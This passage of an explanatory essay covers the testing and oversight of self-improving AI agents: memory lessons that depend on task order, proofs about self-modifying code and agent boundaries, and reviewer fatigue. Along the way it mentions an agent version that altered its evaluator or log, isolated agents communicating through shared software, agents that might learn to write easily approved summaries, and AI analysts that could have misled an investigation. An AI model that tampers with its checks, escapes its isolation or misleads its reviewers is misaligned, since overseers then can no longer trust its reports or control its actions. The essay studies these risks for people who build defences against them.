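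The order of the tasks mattered even more. WebArena, a set of 812 tasks, usually starts with the easier ones. In that order, the ReasoningBank memory raised the agent's average score by 1.5 points, which could have been chance. With the tasks shuffled, the memory lowered the score by an average of 4.5 points. An engineer who tested the agent only in the usual order might have approved a memory that made the agent worse for real customers, whose requests arrive in no particular order.

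Some of the saved lessons show how this can happen. One agent had to find the distance between two places on a map website that did not always load properly. It estimated the distance with a formula for the shortest line between two points on a globe, which occasionally gave the right answer. The agent saved the formula as a lesson and used it on later tasks, including questions about travel time, where a direct line is a poor guide to the roads. Like Eurisko's rule about energy guns, the lesson was easy to read but misleading. The agent reused the formula more often when it had been saved earlier.

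The team gave the part of the system that writes the lessons more information, such as the marking criteria and whether each click had worked. This recovered 31% of the loss with shuffled tasks. They don't know what caused the rest. They measured only task completion, but a safety test would have much the same problem. A pass shows how an agent behaves with the lessons it has learned so far, and it may learn different ones from later tasks. So people need to test several copies of the agent, with the tasks in different orders, and keep testing after it goes into use.

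### What a proof could cover

A proof could in principle cover every case, including those that no tester thinks of. Most methods of proving things about programs assume that the code doesn't change while it runs. In *Certified Self-Modifying Code* (2007), Hongxu Cai, Zhong Shao and Alexander Vaynberg dropped this assumption. Their logic treats instructions as ordinary data in memory, so a statement about a program can also describe its code at that moment.

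Take an invented program in which one instruction rewrites the next, so that it adds 2 to x instead of 1. The proof would have to connect two statements:

| | The second instruction | x |
|---|---|---|
| Before | "add 1" | 5 |
| After | "add 2" | 7 |

The method lets people prove things about one region of memory at a time, if the code they are checking leaves the rest alone. Cai and his colleagues verified the logic with Coq (now called Rocq) and applied it to programs such as a boot loader, which loads other code when a computer starts.

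In examples like these, people can say in advance what the new code should do, which isn't possible for a language model's responses. The same problem makes it hard to build a Gödel machine on a language model. Someone might prove that an agent's scaffold always gets a second opinion from the model before making a payment, but not that the second opinion will be sensible.

Proof looks more promising for the boundary around an agent. Engineers might prove, without understanding the agent, that no code it writes can change the evaluator or the log. That would have prevented version 114's trick. But the proof would depend on a correct description of the agent's surroundings. OpenAI had meant to isolate its agents, but they communicated through shared software that wasn't designed to keep users apart. A proof about each agent's own code would have missed this channel.

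A boundary also can't make an agent do its job. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* describes a guard that blocked every unauthorised action, but some of the edited programs behind it still failed to do work they were permitted to do. A proof can go out of date, just as a test can. A proof that the program with the stored permissions was correct under the old rules would still have been valid after the service changed, but those rules would no longer have applied.

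### The people doing the checking

All these methods end with a person making a decision. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing agents gradually weakens the skills it requires. They build on a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who described an "irony of automation": the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails.

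A person overseeing an AI agent might approve so many requests, most of them harmless, that they begin to approve them without much thought. They might also get worse at spotting errors because they do less of the underlying work themselves. If the developer then treats quick approvals as a sign of success and trains the agent on them, the agent may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to approve.

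Some evidence supports the earlier steps. The paper cites a study in which experienced programmers took a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Other evidence comes from less similar tasks, such as writing essays with a chatbot. The paper raises the last step, in which training makes the problem worse, only as a possibility.

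One objection is that people will adapt, as they did when they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people using a search engine evaluate results, while people overseeing an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a long plan. That is a good reason to expect people to adapt more slowly, but it doesn't show that they won't adapt. Reviewers of a self-editing agent may also have to adapt again to each new version.

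The paper lists many remedies. Reviewers could record their own opinion before they see the agent's, examine a complete piece of work instead of approving every step, take regular breaks, and sometimes do the task without AI. Nobody should have to review work they benefit from. The paper does not test these measures together, and it acknowledges that monitoring reviewers can turn into surveillance of employees.

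Planting known errors is one of the more useful suggestions, because it puts a number on how much a reviewer misses. Suppose that a manager plants 20 errors in an agent's work and the reviewer finds 12 of them, along with 30 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewer has found 60% of both, so

real errors ≈ 30 / 0.6 = 50

About 20 real errors are therefore still in the work. If the real errors are harder to find, there are more than that.

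AI can take over some of the checking, and METR's investigation is evidence that this helps. The investigators say the work would have been "completely infeasible" without AI analysts in the time they had. But they believe a reasonable human researcher, given the same instructions and enough time, would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. Better instructions improved the results somewhat. Checking the analysts' work was difficult because they wrote over a thousand pages, and short transcript extracts often made little sense on their own.

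A second AI reviewer helps only if it catches problems the first one misses. If each of two reviewers misses 20% of problems and their mistakes are independent, together they miss 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. If they miss the same problems, they still miss 20%. METR's AI analysts ran on a model that had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that they had deliberately misled it, though it found no case of this. Several LessWrong commenters asked why the investigators had not used another company's model. That might have reduced the risk, but models from different companies can also miss the same problems. The investigators could have estimated how much any model missed by adding transcripts with known misconduct and counting how many it reported, as they could for a human reviewer.
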